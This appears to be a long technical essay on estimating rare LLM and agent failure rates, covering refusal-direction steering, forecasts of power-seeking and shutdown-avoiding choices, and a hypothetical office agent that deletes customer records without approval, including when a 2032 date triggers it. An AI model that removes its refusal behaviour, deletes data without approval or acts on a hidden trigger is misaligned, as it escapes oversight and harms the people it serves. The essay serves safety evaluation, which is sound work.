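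A reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a modified model that completes "You are a" with "numbskull" more often than the original does, but with "buffoon" only as often as before. Extrapolating from the modified model would then underestimate the rate of insults. The post's method extrapolates failure rates instead of reweighting runs, but the gap in coverage is the same. Engineers who test self-driving software also face this problem. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn of dangerous underestimates that diagnostics do not detect.

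### Steered models and harmful answers

The experiments so far have tested models that write text or short pieces of code, not agents that call tools over a long run.

Angell and colleagues first showed why a single answer to a prompt is weak evidence. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and collected each model's most likely answer to each request, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A small language model classified the answers as harmful or not.

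| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for part of the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, about 18% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers, which would explain Olmo's entire figure. The same error rate would explain only a small part of the results for the two Llama models.

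To build a proposal, the researchers compare a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and removing part of it from the activations makes the model less likely to refuse. The proposal has three adjustable settings: how much of the direction to remove, how much of the original model's probabilities to mix in at each token, and when to switch back to the original model. The researchers draw a pilot sample with random settings and reweight the harmful answers in it. They then use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that make those answers most likely, and apply these settings to every request.

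The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested on a small set of 20 leading questions. It helped more when the behaviour was rarer.

The brute-force comparison used 10,000 samples per request, so it cannot check probabilities much below one in 10,000. It also excluded requests for which brute force found no harmful answer. It therefore does not cover the smallest estimates, such as Phi-4's probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the request about demeaning someone for their gender. Brute force would need about 200 billion samples to find one harmful answer at that rate. If the steered model missed the ways in which Phi-4 would give a harmful answer, the true probability could be much higher and the 300-million-fold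 effect of rewording much smaller. Qwen's estimate for the same request was exactly zero, which shows only that the proposal's sample contained no harmful answer. One rewording of that request had an estimated probability of 14%.

The high estimates are better supported because ordinary sampling can check them. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. Rewording clearly affects how often models give harmful answers, even if the largest ratio is wrong.

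### Training a proposal for much rarer events

Steering a proposal requires examples of the behaviour, which are hard to get if it happens once in a billion runs. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment. They train a copy of the model on a surrogate, a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, even in runs where the event never happens. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word at each position. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and its strength adjusts automatically to how uneven the importance weights are. After 300 rounds of training, they freeze the copy and draw fresh samples for the estimate.

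The tests covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in outputs of up to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For single words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Naive sampling would need 92 million. After accounting for training the proposal, the method was about 950 times more efficient than naive sampling. In a separate test on five words in ten-token outputs, the Markov chain method of Dorman and colleagues found no instances of the three rarest, which all had probabilities below two in a million.

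The gains were much smaller for compound events. The results below are for two sets of three words in ten tokens of GPT-2 output, at the same accuracy:

| Event | Probability | Naive samples | Proposal samples | Saving with training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "village", in that order | 5.8 in a million | 521,000 | 512 | 7.6-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

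The savings are small partly because these events are more common than the single words above. Training one proposal took as long as drawing about 46,000 ordinary samples, so the method was slower than naive sampling for the most common compound events. How common the events are doesn't explain the difference between the two rows, because the second event is rarer yet needed eight times as many proposal samples. Three words can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to cover all of them.

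Unapproved deletions are probably more like the second event. An agent can use the delete tool, write a script or overwrite the fields, at many points in a run and for many stated reasons. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as a delete command, as the surrogate for an agent. That would work for violations that include the command, but training the proposal on it could make the other routes rarer in the proposal than in the agent. In a small test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal on one word and used it to estimate the probability of either that word or an alternative, and the error was larger than for the original word alone.

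Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same weakness in code. In one of their tasks, the model must compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it writes a plain equality test. They compare a safety fine-tuned model with the model it came from, then reverse the change that fine-tuning made to each token's probability until failures are common. They use one batch of labelled samples to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate in two ways, by reweighting the samples and by extrapolating from the higher failure rates. Across 41 targets, with rates down to about one in 100,000, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way, but it sometimes made large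 errors on whole functions that could fail in several ways. Extrapolation avoided those errors.

### Why no proposal gives a cheap upper bound

All these results are point estimates. If the tester can submit any trajectory to the checker but knows nothing else about which trajectories are violations, a 95% confidence upper bound on the violation probability takes at least as many runs of the proposal as of the real agent, however good the proposal is.

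For a small probability e, such as one in a billion, we can divide all the agent's possible trajectories into 1/e groups, each with a total probability of about e under the real agent. This is possible because a long run can go so many ways that no single trajectory has much probability. The proposal's probabilities for the groups add up to 1, so at least one group must have a probability of e or less under the proposal.

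If every trajectory in that group is a violation, the violation probability is at least e. The chance that n runs of the proposal include nothing from the group is at least (1 − e)ⁿ, and the tester then gets the same labels as if the group were harmless. A tester who reports an upper bound below e after a clean test will therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time in this case, unless (1 − e)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That requires n to be about 3/e, the same number as in the rule of three. For the company's limit of one in a billion, this means about three billion runs, whatever the proposal.

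Bounding the probability with fewer runs requires some knowledge of what violations look like. Arief and colleagues train a classifier to learn the region where failures occur in self-driving tests, then use it to build a sampler that can estimate bounds on the failure probability. An agent's developer might know that records can be deleted only through certain calls, but would also need to know how likely the agent is to make those calls in every situation it could meet.

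Knowing the event's structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed for a point estimate, even without a proposal. To check their results for single words, Yang and colleagues ran the original model normally and, at each position until the word appeared, added up the probability that it would come next. Each run contributes to this estimate even if the word never appears. With about a million runs, they estimated a probability of four in a billion with an error of 0.74%. In the ten-step example, one ordinary run would give the right answer for the delete call, because the agent has a one in 10 million chance of making it at each step. But a reasoning model's earlier thoughts may make the call almost certain before it writes the tool's name. Those thoughts are then the rare event, and most runs would contribute almost nothing. The estimate is still not an upper bound, since the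 agent might be certain to delete records in some situation that none of the runs reached.

Importance sampling gives a lower bound on p without assuming good coverage. The estimate is never negative and its average is p, so it reaches 20 times p in at most 5% of campaigns. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower bound at 95% confidence, provided the weights are exact and the checker raises no false alarms. In the cleanup script example, the usual estimate of one in a million gives a lower bound of one in 20 million. This is above the company's limit of one in a billion, so the 128 runs are enough to stop the release, even though they missed the more common route to deletion.

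### Mixing in the original agent

Training can make a route rarer in the proposal than in the real agent. One safeguard is to use the original agent for some of the runs. Before each run, the tester picks the original agent with probability α and the proposal otherwise, and whichever is picked completes the whole run. The weight is then

w(τ) = P(τ) / [αP(τ) + (1 − α)Q(τ)],

which can never exceed 1/α. With α at one half, no run counts as more than two violations. At worst, the tester needs about 1/α times as many runs as naive sampling, and the estimate remains unbiased even if the proposal never takes some route.

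The choice between models has to be made once for the whole run. Angell and colleagues instead mix in the original model at every token with weight α, which limits the ratio for each token to 1/α but the ratio for a run of T tokens only to (1/α)ᵀ. If α is one half and the run is 100 tokens long, that limit is about 10³⁰, which is far too high to keep the estimate stable.

Mixing makes the estimate less precise when the proposal was already good. In the ten-step example with only the delete call, setting α to one half raises the relative error of an estimate from 128 runs from 7% to 14%, because half the runs come from an agent that almost never commits a violation. Mixing also doesn't help find the cleanup script, which the proposal already runs as often as the agent does. The script would still be absent from 99.9% of campaigns, and the tester would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance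 of seeing it at least once.

Because the weights are now limited, the tester can calculate a valid upper bound without assuming anything about coverage, but the bound is weak. Any set of trajectories with probability e under the original agent has probability at least e/2 under the mixture. If none of the 128 runs contained a violation, the 95% upper bound would therefore be about 4.7%, the same as from 64 clean runs of the original agent alone.

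## Rare inputs and extrapolation from measured probabilities

Changing an agent's choices doesn't help much if the agent breaks the rule only on a rare kind of task. The tester must either search for such tasks or estimate how common they are from tasks on which the agent follows the rule.

### Searching over inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, brought this problem to language models under the name low probability estimation. Yang and colleagues fixed the input and let the model's sampling vary, whereas Wu and Hilton varied the input. They set the temperature to zero, so that each input always gives the same output, and asked how often a random input makes the model choose a particular next token.

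"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions that drew every token independently, producing strings such as random hexadecimal digits or jumbled Spanish words. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities of output tokens, then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so naive sampling would usually miss a given target.

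Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the input instead of the output. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) favours input tokens that raise the target's score. At position i it draws token x with probability

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where pᵢ(x) is the token's ordinary probability, sᵢ(x) is roughly how much the token raises the target's score on average, and T controls the strength of the change. Because ITGIS treats each position separately, it can miss a model that outputs the target only when the last two input tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. It takes a random walk, changing one token at a time, and accepts or rejects each change so that it spends more time on inputs with a high target score.

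The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, do not need an input that produces the target. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the gap would close. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each run's activations, the list of numbers in the model's last hidden layer, into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every part with every remainder, so 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

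QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, and it saves no runs if only one of them determines whether the target appears. If both contribute equally, the number of runs needed falls from about 1/p to about 1/√p. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is a drop from about a billion runs to about 32,000.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores zero, a tenfold overestimate 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7, so the score penalises the more dangerous error more heavily. These are the averages over the eight input distributions:

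| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD, which beat GLD. MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models, probably because combinations of input tokens matter more there. But none of the methods was accurate, and even MHIS's score of 1.48 on the four-layer model is slightly worse than the score a method would get by overestimating every probability tenfold. The researchers had also rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, and a developer would know such probabilities only for more common events.

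QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than the importance samplers. Wu and Hilton conclude that its independence assumption limited its performance.

All four methods give point estimates, and the evidence for them comes from single tokens produced by tiny models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out one unwanted token, whereas the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world. Reweighting also requires each input's probability, which is easy to calculate for independent random tokens but not for customer requests.

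### Estimates that need no example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked, is pursuing methods like activation extrapolation even though they scored worse. Its reason is that importance sampling over inputs doesn't work if the search never finds an input that causes the failure. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability of that code as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the hash as random.

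In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a model checks every input for signs of the current year and behaves well until it finds convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. Hilton hopes that analysing the model's internals would reveal the branch that leads to bad behaviour, even if nobody can write an input that triggers it.

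The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how multiplying measured probabilities can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring them separately takes roughly three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸. This reduction depends entirely on the conditions being independent, as it did for the office agent and its reviewer. If all three conditions have the same cause, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

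ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an algorithm can match the accuracy of random sampling, with the same amount of compute, by analysing a network's structure instead of generalising from examples. The algorithm may need an additional description of that structure.

The main result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs. At each layer, it calculates the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. It then estimates the average output without running the network on any input.

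They tested it on the probability that a value inside the network exceeds a threshold. The algorithm's error was under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take. It continued to beat the other methods tested down to probabilities close to one in 57 million. Naive sampling with 5,700 samples does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,700.

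Training creates patterns in a network that this algorithm does not track. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a version for trained networks would probably need "advice" about which patterns matter, updated as training proceeds. ARC wants to collect this advice during training because the finished weights may not be enough. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, explains that most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. It also says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and has spent little time on realistic input distributions.

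Critics have doubted that ARC's plan can work. In an exchange under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one side considers it essential and extremely hard to work out how to divide a limited computing budget among the many things an explanation of a network could cover. The other side replies that ARC's plan has become much more concrete over the past year and no longer seems to need a solution to that problem.

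The executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimates in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks it very likely that every neural network's behaviour has a good explanation, but puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network at less than 50%. If the approach fails, the director sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

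A developer therefore can't use this approach on an agent today. Hilton accepts that the method would have to follow many sampled tokens and calls to outside programs such as Python, and describes this as "scarily ambitious". Even a successful method would give only a point estimate, because it would rely on unproved assumptions such as independence.

### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

Anthropic's forecasting method requires no knowledge of a model's structure. It starts from each input's elicitation probability, the chance that the input produces the unwanted behaviour in a single sample. Two inputs may both pass a test although one has an elicitation probability of one in a trillion and the other one in 1,000. Measuring the probabilities shows how close each input came to failing, and the method extrapolates from the closest ones:

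1. Draw m inputs at random and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. At the k-th highest score, estimate S as k/m.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. Among n inputs, the highest score should be near the level that a share 1/n of inputs exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the forecast is p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

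The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distribution. Anthropic assumes the Gumbel family, in which the maximum stays below ψ with probability

exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β),

and μ and β are constants. The chance that the maximum exceeds ψ is 1 − exp(−ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. Its logarithm is −(ψ − μ)/β, a straight line in ψ. Single inputs have a tail with the same slope, because the chance that a batch contains a very high score is roughly the batch size times the chance for one input.

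The theory does not establish that these scores belong to the Gumbel family. Anthropic instead argues for this by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computation used. Drawing more inputs and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow the same pattern.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the company measures elicitation probabilities for 1,000 of the office agent's tasks. The highest is one in a million, the tenth highest is one in 100 million, and the eight between them lie on the line joining those two points.

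The highest score is −2.63, with −ln p equal to 13.8 and S equal to 1/1,000. The tenth-highest score is −2.91, with −ln p equal to 18.4 and S equal to 1/100. These two points give a slope a of about −8.0 and a b of about −27.9. Each tenfold increase in the number of tasks therefore raises the highest score by 0.288.

| Tasks drawn | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
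| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |

The last three rows are forecasts and are sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line's upper end were at about one in 3 million instead of one in a million, the forecast for a million tasks would be nine times lower.

The fitted tail also gives an estimate of the violation probability, which is the average elicitation probability over all tasks. The 1,000 measured tasks average about 1.7 in a billion. Including the fitted tail raises the estimate to about 30 in a billion, because 97% of the estimated risk comes from fewer than one in a thousand tasks. About a quarter of the risk comes from the most dangerous millionth of tasks, which a test of 1,000 would almost never include.

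### How far off the forecasts were

Anthropic mainly tested the method on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract a particular answer. For four Claude models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten scores.

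The table gives the typical error as a factor, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The figures for the chance of at least one match are based on 1,000 measured queries.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one matching answer | 20 | 320 |

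For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but a minority with very large errors pushed the average error up to 50. Some of these errors hardly matter, because the true probabilities ranged down to around 10⁻⁴⁰. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. This is better than the bell curve's 72%, but a developer who relied on them would still often underestimate the risk.

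Most of these results concern the probability that the model writes one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic sampled 100 or 500 full answers to each query and checked them for a keyword. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but this test left out the smallest probabilities because 100 or 500 samples are too few to measure them. The top scores lay close to a straight line for many but not all of the substances.

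Anthropic also forecast "misaligned actions", but these were answers to multiple-choice questions. A model wrote 100,000 instructions for AI assistants in different jobs, and the researchers measured how likely each instruction made Claude to choose an option that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the evaluation set had made the bad option the more likely one. No model called a tool, and Anthropic warns that multiple-choice answers may not match behaviour on open-ended prompts.

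The forecasts covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, but the company's ten million runs are four orders of magnitude more than its 1,000 tasks. Anthropic expects the method to extend further but has not tested this. The method also gives no margin of error and assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

Measuring elicitation probabilities would take much more computation for an agent. A violation can happen through any of many different tool calls, so no single pass through the model gives its probability. Running each of 1,000 tasks 1,000 times would take a million runs, and the company would still usually see no violations on a task where the probability is one in a million. A task with no observed violations has no usable score, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Anthropic suggests importance sampling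 to reduce the computation. But if the proposal distribution misses a way of deleting records, the measured scores will be too low, which will introduce an error into the fitted line and the forecast.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach keeps the input fixed and extrapolates across versions of the model. Developers often have a version with less safety training, which fails far more often. In 2026 two researchers, one at MIT and one at the AI company Goodfire, published a method called Logit Path Extrapolation that blends the two versions. A model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The blend uses

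α × (original model's score) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's score),

so α = 1 gives the original and α = 0 the less safe version. The researchers measure the failure rate of several blends in which failure is common. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, using only rates below 50%, and extend it to α = 1.

Suppose the blends at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 fail 30, 10 and 3 times in 100 runs each. The rate falls about threefold with each step of 0.1, so extending the line to α = 1 gives about one failure in 1,000 runs. Measuring that rate directly to within 10% would take about 100,000 runs.

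The researchers tested the method on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and a copy whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They took harmful requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method separated the two groups as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling. But this test measures only how well the method ranks requests. Estimates that were all ten times too low would produce the same ranking, so the reduction in runs does not apply to measuring a rate. A similar method by Reichherzer and colleagues provides better evidence on accuracy, since its estimates were mostly close to direct measurements. Both tests used written text or code, not agents calling tools.

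The reader's objection about "numbskull" and "buffoon" was aimed at this method. The original model says "numbskull" once in a million runs and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Suppose the less safe model says "numbskull" in 10% of runs and "buffoon" no more often than the original does. As α rises, the rate of "numbskull" falls steadily from 10% to one in a million. "Buffoon" becomes the more common insult only once α passes 0.8, when each has a rate of about one in 100,000. Testing a blend 100 times would almost never produce a "buffoon", so the fit looks excellent and predicts one insult in a million runs, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

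Training the less safe model to insult people in more ways may not fix this. The same reader pointed out that that model could learn to give "numbskull" a score so high that it would outweigh the original model's preferences in every blend. The reader suggested capping how many times more likely any token can be under the blend than under the original model. The researchers replied that this was closer to importance sampling than to extrapolation.

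For an agent, such a limit would give a lower bound on the violation rate without any assumption about the trend. Suppose the blend can at most double a token's probability, at no more than ten points in a run, and otherwise behaves like the original agent. Then no trajectory is more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely under the blend. If the blend violates the rule in 5% of runs, the original must violate it in at least 5%/1,024, or about one run in 20,000. To state this at 95% confidence, the tester would replace the 5% with its lower 95% confidence bound.

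### A date that breaks every forecast

Activation extrapolation, the extreme-value forecast and the blending method all assume that the unseen tail continues the trend in the data. There is already evidence against the simplest version of this assumption, which fits a bell curve to the scores. Hilton reports that ARC's bell curve did not describe the tails of the models' scores well. Anthropic's bell curve, fitted to every elicitation score, was too low 72% of the time. Using only the ten highest scores helps when the rarest failures are more extreme versions of the ones already measured, but some failures have a separate cause.

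Suppose the office agent's elicitation probabilities follow the line in the worked forecast exactly, except when a document in the task contains the date 1 January 2032. The agent then treats the approval rule as expired and deletes the records every time. One task in 100,000 contains this date, perhaps as the end date of a contract.

A test of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks has a 99% chance of including no such document, in which case the ten highest scores lie perfectly on the line. The company could also check the method by using 100 of its tasks to forecast the highest probability among the other 900, but this check would not reveal the effect of the date either.

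| | Forecast | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected violations in ten million runs | 0.3 | 100 |
| Highest elicitation probability among a million tasks | 1 in 340 | 1, almost certainly |

The violation probability is more than 300 times the forecast. Deployment tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks, so a change in how customers use the agent did not cause the error.

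Blending the agent with a less safe version would not reveal the problem, because every blend would receive the same 1,000 tasks. The extrapolated rates could be exactly right for those tasks and still miss the effect of the date. Activation extrapolation would fail similarly. Suppose the delete call's score is on average 20 points below the highest score, with a standard deviation of 3. Under a bell curve, the chance that the gap closes is about one in 77 billion. But if the agent has an internal signal for the date, that signal stays off throughout the test, so the data don't show how far it would move the score. QLD only recombines activations from the test, and none of them contains the signal.

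Importance sampling over inputs might find the date if each matching digit slightly raised the delete call's score. If the score changes only when the whole date is right, partial matches cannot guide the search.

Without assuming anything about the tail, the company can conclude from its 1,000 tasks only that, at 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of all tasks have an elicitation probability above the highest one measured. Each of those tasks could be certain to produce a violation, so however well a curve fits the measured probabilities, the upper bound on the violation probability is 0.3%, the same as from 1,000 clean runs.

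A developer who suspects that dates matter can test them directly. About 3,650 runs, one for each day of the next ten years, would expose this agent, since it fails every time. The search is harder if the agent also checks whether other details, such as the name of the president, fit the date. Hilton suggests randomising many such details so that at least a few combinations might pass the agent's checks. Those combinations could still be too rare for sampling to find, so Hilton wants an estimator that can detect the failure from the model's internals.

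## Reaching a rare event in stages

A violation that happens once in a million runs may be the last of several steps, each fairly common among the runs that completed the one before. Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of each step separately. The tester runs the agent normally and saves a copy of every run that reaches the first step, then starts new runs from those copies and repeats the process at each step until some runs contain the violation. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which applies the method to a statistical problem without agents, traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

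Let E₁, E₂, …, Eₘ be the levels, where a run has to reach each one before the next and Eₘ is the violation itself. Then

p = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₘ | Eₘ₋₁),

where P(E₂ | E₁) is the share of runs at the first level that go on to reach the second.

Suppose there are five levels and one in ten runs at each level passes. The violation probability is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per level, about 100 pass each level, so each measured share has a relative error of √(0.9/100), or 9.5%. If these errors are independent, their squares add, and the product of the shares has a relative error of √5 × 9.5%, or about 21%. Naive sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to be as precise, compared with 5,000 here. With nine such levels, the probability would be one in a billion. The staged test would then take 9,000 runs and have an error of 28%, while naive sampling would need 12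 billion runs for the same precision.

Splitting doesn't require token probabilities, so it works even if the tester can only run the model. It also works when the event is rare because of the environment, unlike importance sampling over the agent's own choices. For example, if one level is a timeout of the approval service, the tester measures how often timeouts occur, then starts many runs from just after a timeout.

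### The office agent in four stages

To delete customer records without approval, the office agent might have to find the records, gain permission to change them, prepare a delete command and run it. These are invented results for 2,000 runs at each stage:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the customer records | 100 | 5% |
| Gains write access to the database | 40 | 2% |
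| Prepares a delete command without approval | 20 | 1% |
| Runs the command | 200 | 10% |

The product is one in a million. If all the saved runs at a stage are equally likely to reach the next, the relative error is about 30%. Naive sampling would need 11 million runs to match that.

This point estimate is unbiased if the levels are fixed in advance and the saved states are complete. Dividing it by 20 then gives a lower bound at 95% confidence, as with importance sampling, and the 8,000 runs would be enough to stop the release.

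A saved state has to include everything that could affect the rest of the run:

- the files, the database and any messages already sent
- the agent's accounts, permissions and login tokens, with their expiry times
- the clock and the condition of outside services
- the model's whole context, including its hidden reasoning and any notes it keeps

Suppose the agent prepared its delete command because the approval service was down. If the tester restores the database but restarts the approval service, the agent may get a clear refusal and stop. The estimated share of runs that go from the last stage to the deletion would then be too low. The tester has to restore the agent's hidden reasoning for the same reason, but a customer can't do this if the provider conceals it. A tester also can't rewind a real third-party website, so a simulation has to replace it.

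The random numbers are an exception. Each restarted run needs new ones, or it may simply repeat the run it came from.

### What can go wrong

**A route that skips the stages.** Splitting can also miss the cleanup script that importance sampling missed. The agent runs the script in nine of every million runs. If the script has its own access to the database, those runs skip the first three stages, so splitting doesn't make them more common. Only about 2% of campaigns would include such a run among their first 2,000, and the rest would usually give an estimate of about one in a million when the true probability is ten in a million.

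Many versions of splitting replace named stages with a numerical score and keep, say, the top tenth of runs at each level, but the score can rank runs wrongly. Suppose the score is the number of database commands the agent has issued. A run in which the agent checks every record gets a high score, but an agent that mistakes an empty reply for approval might delete the duplicates after two commands. Keeping the top tenth would discard most of the runs that were about to end in a violation.

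The ideal score is the chance of a violation from the current point onward. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token this chance is p itself, so calculating the score would solve the original problem. A model could learn to approximate the score from past runs, but a million ordinary runs would contain about one violation. Yang and colleagues give "deleted important data" as an example of an event that is easy to define but has no natural measure of progress.

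Wrong thresholds cause errors too. Engineers have long used a relative of splitting called subset simulation to estimate how often structures fail. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional version on a program that reads handwritten digits, measuring how often slight changes to an image changed the program's answer. Across 100 images, it estimated 9.6 failures per 1,000, while a million trials per image gave 4.0. They attribute the 2.4-fold overestimate to a threshold that was too loose. Their own method, which learns its score from examples of failures, was almost exactly right, but failures this common supply plenty of examples.

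**Too few distinct ancestors.** The last stage of the office agent's test started 2,000 runs from only 20 saved states, 100 from each. The 10% deletion rate could mean that the agent runs its command one time in ten from every state, or that one state in ten makes deletion certain. In the second case, all 100 restarts from a state end the same way, so the test amounts to 20 observations. The relative error of the last share is then 67% instead of 7%, and there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 states leads to deletion, which would make the whole estimate zero.

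The 20 states may also descend from only a few of the original tasks. Testers can check this by tracing each deletion back to its first run and counting the distinct origins. Repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results gives a more realistic estimate of the error than the formula does.

### Milestone tests from prepared states

The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024 to measure dangerous capabilities, is the closest thing to splitting in published tests of agents. They divided a long task into ordered milestones, prepared a starting state for each and ran the agent a few times from each one. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. Unlike in splitting, the agent doesn't have to reach the starting states itself.

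Later that year Højmark and colleagues analysed the method as a statistical estimator. It had less random error than naive sampling but was biased, and it underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. They attributed this to the method's restrictive assumptions. This evidence does concern tool-using agents, though the events were successes at difficult tasks rather than violations.

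The method can underestimate success because a run that passes one milestone is often more likely to pass the next. Suppose the office agent concludes in one of every 1,000 runs that the approval rule no longer applies, and then gains access, prepares the command and runs it. In all other runs it does none of these things. If the tester starts each of these three stages from a prepared state without that conclusion in the context, the agent reaches the conclusion again, and passes the stage, in only one of every 1,000 runs. Multiplying the three measured rates gives one in a billion, but the true rate is one in 1,000, a million times higher. Splitting would avoid this error because the saved context would contain the agent's conclusion.

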